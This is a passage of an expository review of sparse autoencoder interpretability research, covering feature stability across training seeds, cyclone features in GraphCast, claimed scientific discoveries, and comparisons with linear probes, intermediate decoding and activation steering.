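### Unstable features in a shared space

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, counting two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

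| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

In this table, SAEs that reconstruct better are less stable. Longer training made the TopK SAE more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion training vectors.

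Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words. This is only partly reassuring for weather research, because unstable features also tend to be active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A cyclone feature could also be unstable, since only about 0.01% of GraphCast's nodes are inside a cyclone.

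Unstable features don't reappear individually from run to run, but together they span a similar space. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features describe another run's unstable features almost as well as they describe the ones they came from. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but different runs placed them in similar spaces.

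The artificial data show that this mechanism is possible, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. The shared space in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane, with an effective size of 450 to 500 dimensions (59% to 65% of the layer's 768), so knowing that a feature lies in it reveals little about the feature's meaning.

Stability was better than automatic descriptions at distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one. On a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had descriptions that scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A similar check for GraphCast would be to train several SAEs on an untrained version.

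### Whether partners have the same effect

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a lenient threshold for calling two features the same. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its partner from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature. Across two image models, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the other dictionary consisted of random directions.

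The same error, measured at the layer where the features are removed, is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the features' strengths agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the strengths agree perfectly, ρ and r are both 1, and a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. The limit is 0.25, so passing would take a cosine of at least 0.875. Two features can therefore count as shared even though removing one has a different effect from removing the other. In Li's main test, this formula correctly predicted the result at the output for at least 98.7% of pairs. However, Li's SAEs learned from only 4,000 images, and more data might have produced closer matches.

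Liu and colleagues point out that earlier SAE studies of GraphCast used a single SAE per layer. Those studies can't show whether the best cyclone feature in another SAE would strengthen Hurricane Ida in the same way.

### Eighty dictionaries for GraphCast

Liu and colleagues trained five SAEs with different seeds on each of GraphCast's 16 layers. They checked whether the SAEs divide up the 205 cyclones of 2018 and 2019 in a similar way, rather than trying to pair up features between them.

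They scored every feature with the measures described earlier. F1 measures position, and rank correlation with low pressure measures pressure structure. The intensity measure is the gap between the feature's peak strength and the deepest pressure anomaly inside the storm's outline, after both are rescaled.

At layer 8, the best feature's median F1 for position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five SAEs. Feature 613, which followed Hurricane Dorian, had the highest score. It also had the largest lead over the second-best feature in its SAE, 0.308, while in another SAE the lead was only 0.027. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE might not have concluded that GraphCast has a cyclone feature.

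The F1 of 0.48 that MacMillan and Ouellette reported comes from a probe, not a median over time steps, so it doesn't belong in this range. But the range shows how much a single SAE's score can depend on its seed.

### How many features share a storm

The effective number of features, N, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For example, the four best position features in the dictionary that contains feature 613 have F1 scores of 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. These add up to 1.055, so the shares are 0.485, 0.192, 0.176 and 0.146, and

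N = 1 / (0.235 + 0.037 + 0.031 + 0.021) ≈ 3.1

To measure how far position and pressure structure rely on the same features, Liu and colleagues took the smaller of each feature's two shares. Suppose four features have position shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and pressure shares of 0.6, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The smaller shares are 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two that remain are 0.83 and 0.17, which gives an N of about 1.4. Almost all the overlap is in one feature. (N shows how concentrated the overlap is, not how large.)

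They applied this to the four best position features in each of the five SAEs at layer 8.

| Property | Effective number, out of four |
|---|---|
| Position | 3.08 to 3.94 |
| Intensity | 2.57 to 3.97 |
| Pressure structure | 1.16 to 2.88 |
| Overlap of position and pressure structure | 1.39 to 2.88 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that each property involves several features, that position and pressure structure share some of them, and that this arrangement recurs even though the features change. In one SAE, different features best matched position and pressure structure.

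This is weaker evidence of recurrence than it seems. With only four features, N has to lie between 1 and 4, and these four are the best of 4,096. If three of them had equal scores, the fourth would have to score more than six times as high as each of them to bring N for position below 2. They also settled on four features after looking at one of the dictionaries, and their figures for a whole dictionary come only from that one.

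Some of the overlap is probably also built into the measures. A feature that is active outside the storm loses precision and also tends to lose pressure correlation, because the pressure there is higher. This link isn't automatic, since two of the four features in the example had a negative pressure correlation, so the leading position feature's positive correlation in all 80 dictionaries is informative.

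### Six hours ahead

The shift in what the leading features match is better evidence. Around layer 8, they begin to shift from matching the present storm to matching the storm six hours ahead. At each layer, Liu and colleagues used the best position feature from each of the five SAEs and took the median result. Because this test compares each feature only with itself, it matters much less that some seeds produce better cyclone features than others.

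Intensity showed almost no change with depth, but this test could hardly have detected one. It compares the same feature activity with the present storm and with the later one. If the activity peaks inside both storm outlines, the difference between the two comparisons is just the change in the storm's intensity, whichever feature is used. The intensity changes of strengthening and weakening storms also tend to cancel out.

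Liu and colleagues didn't vary the size or sparsity of the dictionaries, or the number of leading features they compared. They studied one model, two years of weather and single forecast steps. They also can't tell where the overlap between position and pressure structure comes from. It could come from real storms, where the two are correlated, from GraphCast encoding them together, or from the SAE combining them.

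### Feature, group or subspace

A single feature may be the wrong unit for something as variable as a storm, even though it is the easiest to name and edit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a concept that varies continuously. A small group of features can together span the whole range, or many features can each cover one part of it. Storms vary continuously in size, strength and position. If GraphCast's SAEs represent them in the second way, different seeds could divide the range at different places, and no single feature would represent all cyclones.

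One response is to keep only features that recur across training runs. In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues drew conclusions only from patterns that held across separately trained dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across many runs. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the training made some of its features less stable.

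Another way to get more consistent features is to change the training. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On a small language model, the share of live features common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained live in one of these SAEs. At those rates, the number of shared features would rise from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn much the same features, but they didn't test one.

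Groups of features and the subspaces they span depend less on the random seed than individual features do. In the colour example, no feature in one dictionary matches a feature in the other at a cosine of 0.7, but the three features in each dictionary span the same plane. The drawback is that a plane doesn't identify a specific concept, and a large enough subspace will contain almost any direction. If a group is chosen by how well it matches a catalogue, and there are enough features to choose from, it becomes a probe trained on the catalogue's labels.

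Ablation could help settle the choice of unit for GraphCast. A researcher could remove the leading cyclone feature of each of the five layer-8 SAEs in turn from a forecast of Hurricane Ida, then compare the five forecasts. Repeating this with the top four features, and then with the whole subspace they span, would show how large the unit has to be before the forecasts agree. Removing random subspaces of the same size would show whether the forecasts agree only because so much of the activation vector is gone.

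## Can a feature tell scientists something they did not know?

Even a feature that appeared in every dictionary might represent only what meteorologists already know. Researchers who hope to make discoveries with SAEs make three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The SAE recovered a known concept without labels | Labels kept out of training, and a better match than chance or a simple method would give |
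| The SAE found a real distinction that the labels lack | The labels don't predict the feature, and people who can't see its activity can make the same distinction in new examples |
| A feature led to a new fact about nature | A prediction that holds up in new observations or experiments, with other explanations ruled out |

At most, GraphCast's sea-ice features recover something known, because satellites already measure the ice. Simon and Zou found a Nudix feature that pointed to a label missing from one database, but biologists already knew the motif. The woodland types in satellite embeddings might reflect a real distinction that the maps lack, but nobody has checked them in the field.

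### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are strong tools for listing concepts the researcher hasn't thought of, even though they may be weak tools for acting on a concept the researcher already has in mind. They use this distinction to explain the mixed results on language models. In one comparison across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting a concept, and both prompting and further training beat it at steering the model.

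They attribute the detection results to the SAE losing information. The encoder computes the feature strengths from the activation vector, so the strengths can't contain anything the vector lacks, and the reconstruction is never perfect. A researcher who has labels can train a probe on the vector itself and lose nothing. As for steering, developers already train chatbots to follow instructions, so asking for a concept usually works.

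Researchers need to have a concept in mind before they can train a probe for it. If they don't have one, an SAE can give them a list of features that is short enough to search and specific enough to be useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues used such a list to find what predicts outcomes such as clicks on a headline. They trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" then became a hypothesis about what attracts clicks.

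The best reason to expect SAEs to work here is that scientists can test a hypothesis without using the feature that suggested it. For example, anyone can mark which headlines mention surprise and compare their clicks with those of other headlines. This check would still give the right answer if the feature missed half of the headlines that mention surprise, or also responded to something else. When a feature is used for detection or steering, the same errors directly harm the result.

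This reasoning is sound for headlines, because a language model can quickly label thousands of them for any concept. Checking a protein feature may require a laboratory experiment, and checking a weather feature may require waiting years for new storms. Scientists also need a name for the concept before they can check it, and the features most likely to be new to science are the hardest to name.

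Lost information also limits discovery. A concept lost in the SAE's reconstruction won't appear among its features, and checking the features that do appear won't reveal the missing one. Rare concepts are probably most at risk, as they were in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data.

Peng and colleagues don't treat the distinction as a strict rule, and they cite newer work in which SAEs do better on known concepts. Their two main examples of success both come from language. In the other example, a feature for "rabbit" was active before a model began the line of verse that it would end with that word. Researchers already knew the concept of a rabbit, but they learned that the model planned its rhyme. Similarly, finding that a familiar weather pattern has an unexpected role in GraphCast would teach scientists something about GraphCast but not necessarily about the atmosphere.

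### Fish anatomy and butterfly wings

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that never saw human labels would still find the concepts people had labelled. Their host model was DINOv3, an image network that also learned without labels, and they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million patches of ordinary photographs. They then looked for the feature that best matched each of 151 classes, such as people, roads and waterfalls, that annotators had outlined in a different image collection, ADE20K.

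They scored each match by average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall when the patches are ranked by the feature's strength. A perfect feature scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of patches in the class.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a score of at least 0.3 | Purity of the 16 strongest patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 3% | 80% |
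| PCA | 0.093 | 8% | 61% |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 8% | 70% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.224 | 26% | 75% |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.389 | 58% | 79% |

K-means groups similar patches. SemiNMF, like an SAE, adds up directions with non-negative strengths, but it doesn't force most strengths to zero.

The SAEs found far more of the classes, though the comparison favours them. K-means put each patch in one of 16,384 groups, so a class that covers 1% of patches would fill about 160 groups of average size, and no single group could match it. The k-means groups were purer than the ReLU SAE's features, and fewer, larger groups might have scored better. PCA had only 256 directions, so the SAE had 64 times as many candidates for each class. It would have been useful to include a random dictionary of the same size.

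The results also depend heavily on the model the SAE is trained on. Beattie and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on Perception Encoder, a network that learned from images and text together. This SAE had twice as many active features as the DINOv3 SAE and reconstructed activations better, but only 9% of classes had a feature that scored at least 0.3. A concept that seems missing from the data may therefore only be hard to extract from the network studied.

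The test was also easier than a real search. The SAE was trained without the labels, but the researchers used them to pick the best of 16,384 features for each class. A biologist looking for an unnamed trait would have no labels for choosing a feature.

The same limitation applies to their test on fish. They trained an SAE on 56,300 fish images and compared its features with 10 body parts outlined in 4,600 other images. Seven of the ten parts had a feature that scored at least 0.3, and the average was 0.543. Common parts scored much better than rare ones. Some of this difference is automatic, because even a random feature has a higher average precision on a common part. If the rest is real, SAEs would be less useful for finding rare traits.

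A test on *Heliconius* butterflies came closer to real use. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* mimic each other so closely that biologists took decades to work out the small differences in their wings. To find these differences, Beattie and colleagues took each feature's highest strength on each image and calculated

selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

The score is 1 if the feature separates two subspecies perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. Calculating it requires only the subspecies name of each butterfly, with no description of its wings.

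In each of three pairs of mimics, the top-ranked feature matched a trait that specialists already use: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on the hindwing, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. At least three of the top five features for each pair matched a known trait, but the five could come from different SAEs, so some may represent the same trait. A coauthor who specializes in these wing patterns judged the matches, and the study did not compare them with matches for randomly chosen features.

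The ranking also revealed a mistake in the data. The specimen labelled *melpomene* that most strongly activated the ray feature was actually an *erato*. This is a discovery, but only about the collection. Beattie and colleagues don't claim any new biology and leave the search for it to future work. One way to start would be to take highly ranked features that match no known trait and ask specialists to look for the difference in new specimens.

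### Galaxies outside the questionnaire

In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers classify galaxies by answering a series of questions, starting with whether a galaxy looks smooth or has visible features such as a disc. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) used images from the Euclid space telescope to look for kinds of galaxy that the questions do not cover.

Wu and Walmsley trained Matryoshka SAEs on two networks. The first, Zoobot, was trained to predict Galaxy Zoo volunteers' answers. The second, a masked autoencoder, was trained without these answers to fill in images with 90% of their area hidden. For each feature, they found the strongest rank correlation with any of 46 Galaxy Zoo answers. The table shows the averages of these correlations.

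| | Zoobot | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 principal components | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 5 most frequently active SAE features | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| First 64 principal components | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 64 most frequently active SAE features | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The paper's formula for random features gives about 0.06 for Zoobot and 0.01 for the masked autoencoder. These are slightly higher than the published values, but all the scores in the table are far above them.

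Zoobot's first few principal components mostly repeat information from the questionnaire. This is unsurprising because the network learned to predict the answers. After about the first 30 components, Wu and Walmsley could no longer identify what each one represented. The SAE features stayed related to the answers much further down the list.

None of these scores can show that a feature is new. A high correlation means the feature repeats something volunteers already record, while a low one could mean a new kind of galaxy or noise. Wu and Walmsley also tried to predict each feature from all the volunteers' answers at once. They note that a feature the answers can't predict may be new, but may also be polysemantic.

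The evidence for new distinctions therefore comes from looking at the images that activate each feature most strongly. One Zoobot feature seems to represent dust lanes in disc galaxies seen edge-on, and another seems to represent elliptical galaxies with a bluer companion. The questionnaire has no answer for either. Astronomers have known about dust lanes for a long time, so that feature is missing from the labels but is not new to astronomy. Astronomers could test whether the companions are physically close to the elliptical galaxies, since two galaxies that look close together may be at very different distances. Wu and Walmsley report no such follow-up, and no test in which people sorted new images without knowing how strongly the features were activated.

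The masked autoencoder seems more likely to reveal something new because the volunteers' categories did not influence it, but its features mostly responded to image faults such as overexposed stars and ghostly reflections. Galaxy Zoo includes answers for such faults, which probably explains the high scores. A feature that matches no astronomical label may therefore be caused by the telescope rather than by anything in the sky. The two networks were also scored on test sets of very different sizes, 2,378 galaxies for Zoobot and 76,061 for the masked autoencoder.

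### Suppressing blue feathers

A name such as "dust lane" is a hypothesis about a feature, and researchers can test it by changing the feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with images of birds. They used CLIP, an image network trained on captioned pictures, and a simple classifier that identifies 200 bird species from CLIP's output with 79.9% accuracy.

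When they selected the wing of a blue jay, the leading feature there seemed to represent "blue feathers". Suppressing it changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They edited only the activations, not the photograph, and added the reconstruction error back, as in the hurricane experiments.

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
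|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

These results are more convincing than a drop in accuracy, because an ornithologist could predict the new species from the feature's name. A random edit might also change the prediction, but would be less likely to produce a species that differs in exactly the right trait. However, these are selected examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such edits work or what happens when they suppress other features active on the same bird.

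They also tested whether an edit affects anything else. Using another network, which labels each part of a scene, they suppressed a feature for sand across a whole photograph. The network then labeled the sandy areas "earth" or "water", and the other labels barely changed.

Such edits show what a feature does to the output, but not what in the image activates it. Image networks mix information from the whole picture, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* reports that the patches where a feature is active are often not the ones that cause the activity. A supposed dust-lane feature might depend instead on the thin outline of an edge-on galaxy. Astronomers could test this by painting out the dust lane and checking whether the feature switches off, though they would learn about the network from this test, not about galaxies.

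### Has any feature led to a confirmed discovery?

As of late 2026, no SAE feature appears to have led to a new finding about nature that later observations or experiments confirmed. The closest case is a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease, which the interpretability company Goodfire describes in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many from dying cells. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from Prima Mente, processes these fragments, and a classifier uses its output to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's. Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients to trace which features the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had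 linked Alzheimer's to methylation (chemical marks on the DNA), not fragment length.

Goodfire then measured fragment lengths directly, without the SAE, much as Peng and colleagues recommend. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate variables, and used 11 of them in a simple logistic regression. It fitted the regression to data from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

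| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

A prediction that holds for new people is the right kind of evidence, but 25 people are too few. The intervals overlap so much that fragment length may be no better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length could reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. The separate study may have collected and sequenced its samples differently, which makes it less likely that the result comes from one laboratory's methods. The combined classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51, which suggests that the signal isn't shared by all brain diseases.

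It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed to the finding. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, and simple probes had shown that Pleiades represents it. The SAE helped single out length from the many signals in the model. Goodfire describes the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation on a page about its work for Prima Mente. Fragment length is easy to measure without an AI model, so a larger study could settle whether it is a valid biomarker.

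Biologists can already compare single-cell models with a large body of experiments, but the agreement is weak. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features from Geneformer and scGPT and measured how features in later layers responded. He then checked whether the effects on genes had the same direction as in experiments that turn down one gene at a time. The directions agreed in 56.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Kendiukhov concludes, as in his earlier study, that the models haven't learned which genes control others.

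Studying only labelled features could also mean missing anything new. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced the connections of all the features in one layer of Geneformer and found that unlabelled features dominated the network. Some of these could represent undescribed biology, but others may represent laboratory effects or serve only the model's own calculations. Scientists can't tell which from a feature's importance to the model, since GraphCast's forecasts also depend on a grid-locked feature that represents no weather.

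## Do simpler methods do as well?

The GraphCast SAE was trained on 2.39 billion activation vectors, and most of its 4,096 features are still unnamed. Simpler methods can answer some of the same questions. They differ from an SAE, and from one another, in what the researcher has to supply and what the answer is about.

### Probes on the whole vector

A linear probe gives every number in the activation vector x its own weight:

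p = σ(w · x + b)

Training on labelled nodes finds the direction w that best separates, say, storm nodes from the rest. For GraphCast this takes only 513 parameters.

In a plain ReLU SAE, a feature's strength depends only on the dot product of the activation vector x with one row of the encoder, so a linear probe could use that row as its weight vector w and rank the nodes at least as well. A TopK feature must also be among the k strongest at its node to be active, and a linear probe can't reproduce that comparison. Still, with enough labels, a probe should usually match or beat a single feature at detecting the labelled concept.

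The comparison for GraphCast's cyclone feature is therefore incomplete. MacMillan and Ouellette compare the feature's F1 of 0.48 with 0.01 for the best single neuron, but the neurons could do much better together. Suppose each of the 512 neurons is normally distributed, independent of the others, and on average 0.2 standard deviations higher inside storms. With one node in 10,000 inside a storm, no single neuron could reach an F1 of even 0.001. Adding up all 512 widens the gap to 0.2 × √512, or about 4.5 standard deviations, and raises the best F1 to about 0.7. Real neurons are correlated, so 0.7 isn't a prediction for GraphCast, but the best single neuron's score is a poor guide to how a probe using all 512 would do.

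As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published that result. MacMillan and Ouellette tested single features and single neurons, and Liu and colleagues compared features with one another.

The closest test is *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025), which trained probes on the full output of Aurora's first stage. The probes told land from sea with 99.9% accuracy. For unusually high temperatures in Europe, they had 95% recall and 96% precision above the 75th percentile, and still had 80% recall and 89% precision (an F1 of 0.84) above the 99th.

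Most of these are easy targets, because Aurora receives the land-sea mask and the air temperature as inputs. A harder one was the K-index, a measure of thunderstorm risk that meteorologists calculate from temperature and moisture at three heights. The probes' recall was 92% for its highest values. All the data come from two and a half days in July 2024, though, so they cover very little variety in the weather.

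### Google DeepMind's negative result

Language-model researchers have compared the two methods more carefully. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to the chatbot Gemma 2. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a chatbot's refusals. They tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training set. They expected SAE features to do well because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data.

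A linear probe on the raw activations generalized better than the SAE features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on new ones. Single SAE features didn't fit the training examples well. Detectors with around 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the explanation is that the SAE loses information. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar test requests, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The lost information seems to matter most in unfamiliar cases. If the same is true of weather models, an SAE would be least reliable on unprecedented storms, but nobody seems to have tested this.

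The SAE did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for telling the two groups of requests apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. They cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising SAE results kept disappearing once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

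In response to these results, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe. That depends on whether a few concepts are enough to define harmful intent, which is a question about the task rather than SAEs. Marks preferred tests in which a person uses their understanding of the features, for example by deleting the ones a detector should ignore. A DeepMind researcher answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't.

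Both points seem right, and either way, a scientist who has a good storm catalogue and wants a storm detector should train a probe. DeepMind's team has since gone further in this direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's move from trying to understand models completely to work it can check on practical tasks.

### Turning hidden layers into weather maps

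Beylich and colleagues measured balance in GraphCast using intermediate decoding. Unlike a probe, which needs labels for every concept, this method needs no labels because it uses the model's own decoder. It adapts a technique that shows which word a language model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer.

Sending an early layer's vectors straight to the decoder works badly. The decoder learned to read only the last layer, and the same information can lie along different directions in earlier layers. Each layer also adds an offset. To correct for both, Beylich and colleagues trained a translator for each layer i:

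x_final ≈ Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ

The matrix Wᵢ and the offset bᵢ are the same everywhere on the globe. For GraphCast, each translator has about 263,000 weights and was trained on 48 million vectors, about 2% of the number used to train the SAE.

They applied the method to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. ArchesWeather has a coarser grid, took far less computing power to train, and forecasts 24 hours ahead instead of six.

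| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers between encoder and decoder | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Error with all of them skipped | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with the full forecast | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Typical size of changes, first to last | 1,500 to 280 km | 740 to 190 km | 1,700 to 800 km |

The errors are squared errors for most variables, relative to a forecast that the weather won't change. The correlations and sizes are for predicted changes in the height of the 500 hPa level.

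All three models produce a rough forecast before their main layers have done anything. Nodes can't exchange information at that stage, but the model receives two successive weather states, which show how the weather is moving, as well as the location and time. The main layers then improve the forecast almost one by one, correcting large patterns before small ones and pressure before humidity. Since the three models have quite different designs, this order probably reflects the forecasting task more than the design.

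Some of the early skill may come from the translators. Each one learns to predict the last layer's vectors, which contain the finished forecast, so the translator for the earliest stage is a small linear forecasting model. Fitting a translator to the output of an untrained encoder would show how much skill the translator can produce on its own.

The method can also fail because a translator can only rotate, stretch and shift the vectors. If an early layer represents something in a form that no linear transformation can convert, the decoded map will miss it. Beylich and colleagues checked which numbers vary together at each layer, and found that the layers agreed much better after translation, though less so in ArchesWeather. They warn that a few highly variable directions can dominate this check and hide a mismatch in something subtle but physically important.

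Intermediate decoding also can't isolate the part of a layer's vector that represents one concept, such as a hurricane, because it decodes the whole vector into a forecast. In slides for a talk, Beylich and colleagues name this limitation and list principal components and SAEs as next steps. The decoded maps also can't show anything the decoder doesn't output. GraphCast doesn't forecast sea ice, for example, so a decoded map wouldn't reveal a sea-ice feature.

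Combining the two methods might answer one of the open questions about Hurricane Ida. If a researcher scaled the cyclone feature at layer 8 and decoded the result immediately, the remaining eight layers could not restore the balance between wind and pressure. If the decoded storm were still balanced, the balance would have to come from the edit itself or from the translator and decoder.

### A tool for exploring GraphCast

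Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, released a companion tool for examining GraphCast's vectors. The user draws a circle on a map, and the tool finds the principal components of the vectors inside it and maps them over the whole globe. With a circle over the Sahel, the leading component looked much like a world map of near-surface humidity. With a circle around a trough of low pressure over North America, the leading component had a negative patch to the west of each trough and a positive one to the east.

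Tempest and colleagues judged these matches by eye and present them as preliminary. The Sahel has a very sharp boundary between moist and dry air, so humidity was likely to dominate any circle drawn there. Their tables also show the limits of studying single neurons. At least six of the seven neurons that contributed most to the humidity pattern were also among the top contributors to the trough pattern.

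### Seasons and storms in Aurora

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, used principal components to study how a small version of Aurora organises the weather. For each day of 2005, they took the activations over the United States from the model's most compressed layer and calculated their average and spread across the region. The leading component accounted for 24% of the variance and separated winter from summer, though spring and autumn overlapped. It hardly changed when they resampled the days.

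Stormy days did not form a separate cluster. Kasteleyn and Lucic compared 17 of them with 30 calm days from the hurricane season, and the two groups overlapped even along the line between their averages.

This doesn't mean that Aurora has no direction for storms. Principal components are ranked by variance, and a pattern that is present with strength s on a share p of the nodes contributes a variance of

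p(1 − p)s²

A pattern of strength s that is present half the time contributes a variance of 0.25s². A cyclone pattern present on one node in 10,000 contributes about 0.0001s², so it would have to be 50 times as strong to rank equally high. Averaging over the whole United States weakens a storm's signal further. Kasteleyn and Lucic also point to their small sample and to their definition of a storm, which used only wind speed. Representing a rare pattern reduces an SAE's reconstruction error only slightly too, but its dictionary has room for thousands of them.

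They also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces activations back to the inputs. It starts with the activations of interest and passes their relevance R backwards, one layer at a time:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + ε)

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to neuron j in the next layer. Each neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, and ε prevents division by a number close to zero.

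For the Great Storm of 1987, which hit north-western Europe, relevance was concentrated on the storm's head and fronts. In a baseline case, relevance followed fixed geography, such as the mountains of Scandinavia. Masking the most relevant 1% of the North Atlantic region changed the forecast pressure 3.3 times as much as masking a random 1%.

The random mask is a weak control because most of its points fall on ordinary weather. Masking the points with the lowest pressure or strongest wind might change the forecast just as much, without tracing relevance. The test also covers only one storm. Relevance propagation can show where in the input a representation came from, but not which concept the model formed from it.

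### Steering with a difference of averages

Editing a model doesn't require an SAE either. In *Physics Steering*, Fear and colleagues steered the fluid model Walrus with the difference between two averages:

δ = average activations with vortices − average activations without

Adding a multiple of δ to the activations pushes the forecast towards vortices, and subtracting it does the opposite. This requires two sets of simulations but no dictionary or further training. Unlike scaling an SAE feature, it can also introduce something the model isn't yet representing. The result is clearer than anything Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found with an SAE on Walrus, although they studied an earlier block and didn't try to steer the flow.

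The drawback is that δ contains every difference between the two sets. If the flows with vortices are also faster or at a later stage, δ will include speed and time. A researcher can limit this in a simulation by changing one setting and keeping the others fixed, but not in the real atmosphere, where days with hurricanes are also warmer and mostly fall in certain months. Matching stormy and calm nodes by place and season would help.

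### Is there always superposition to undo?

The usual argument for SAEs assumes that the host model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) questions whether this holds for PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use, road traffic and local weather. Simple linear models often do as well as PatchTST on these tasks, which suggests there may be few concepts to store.

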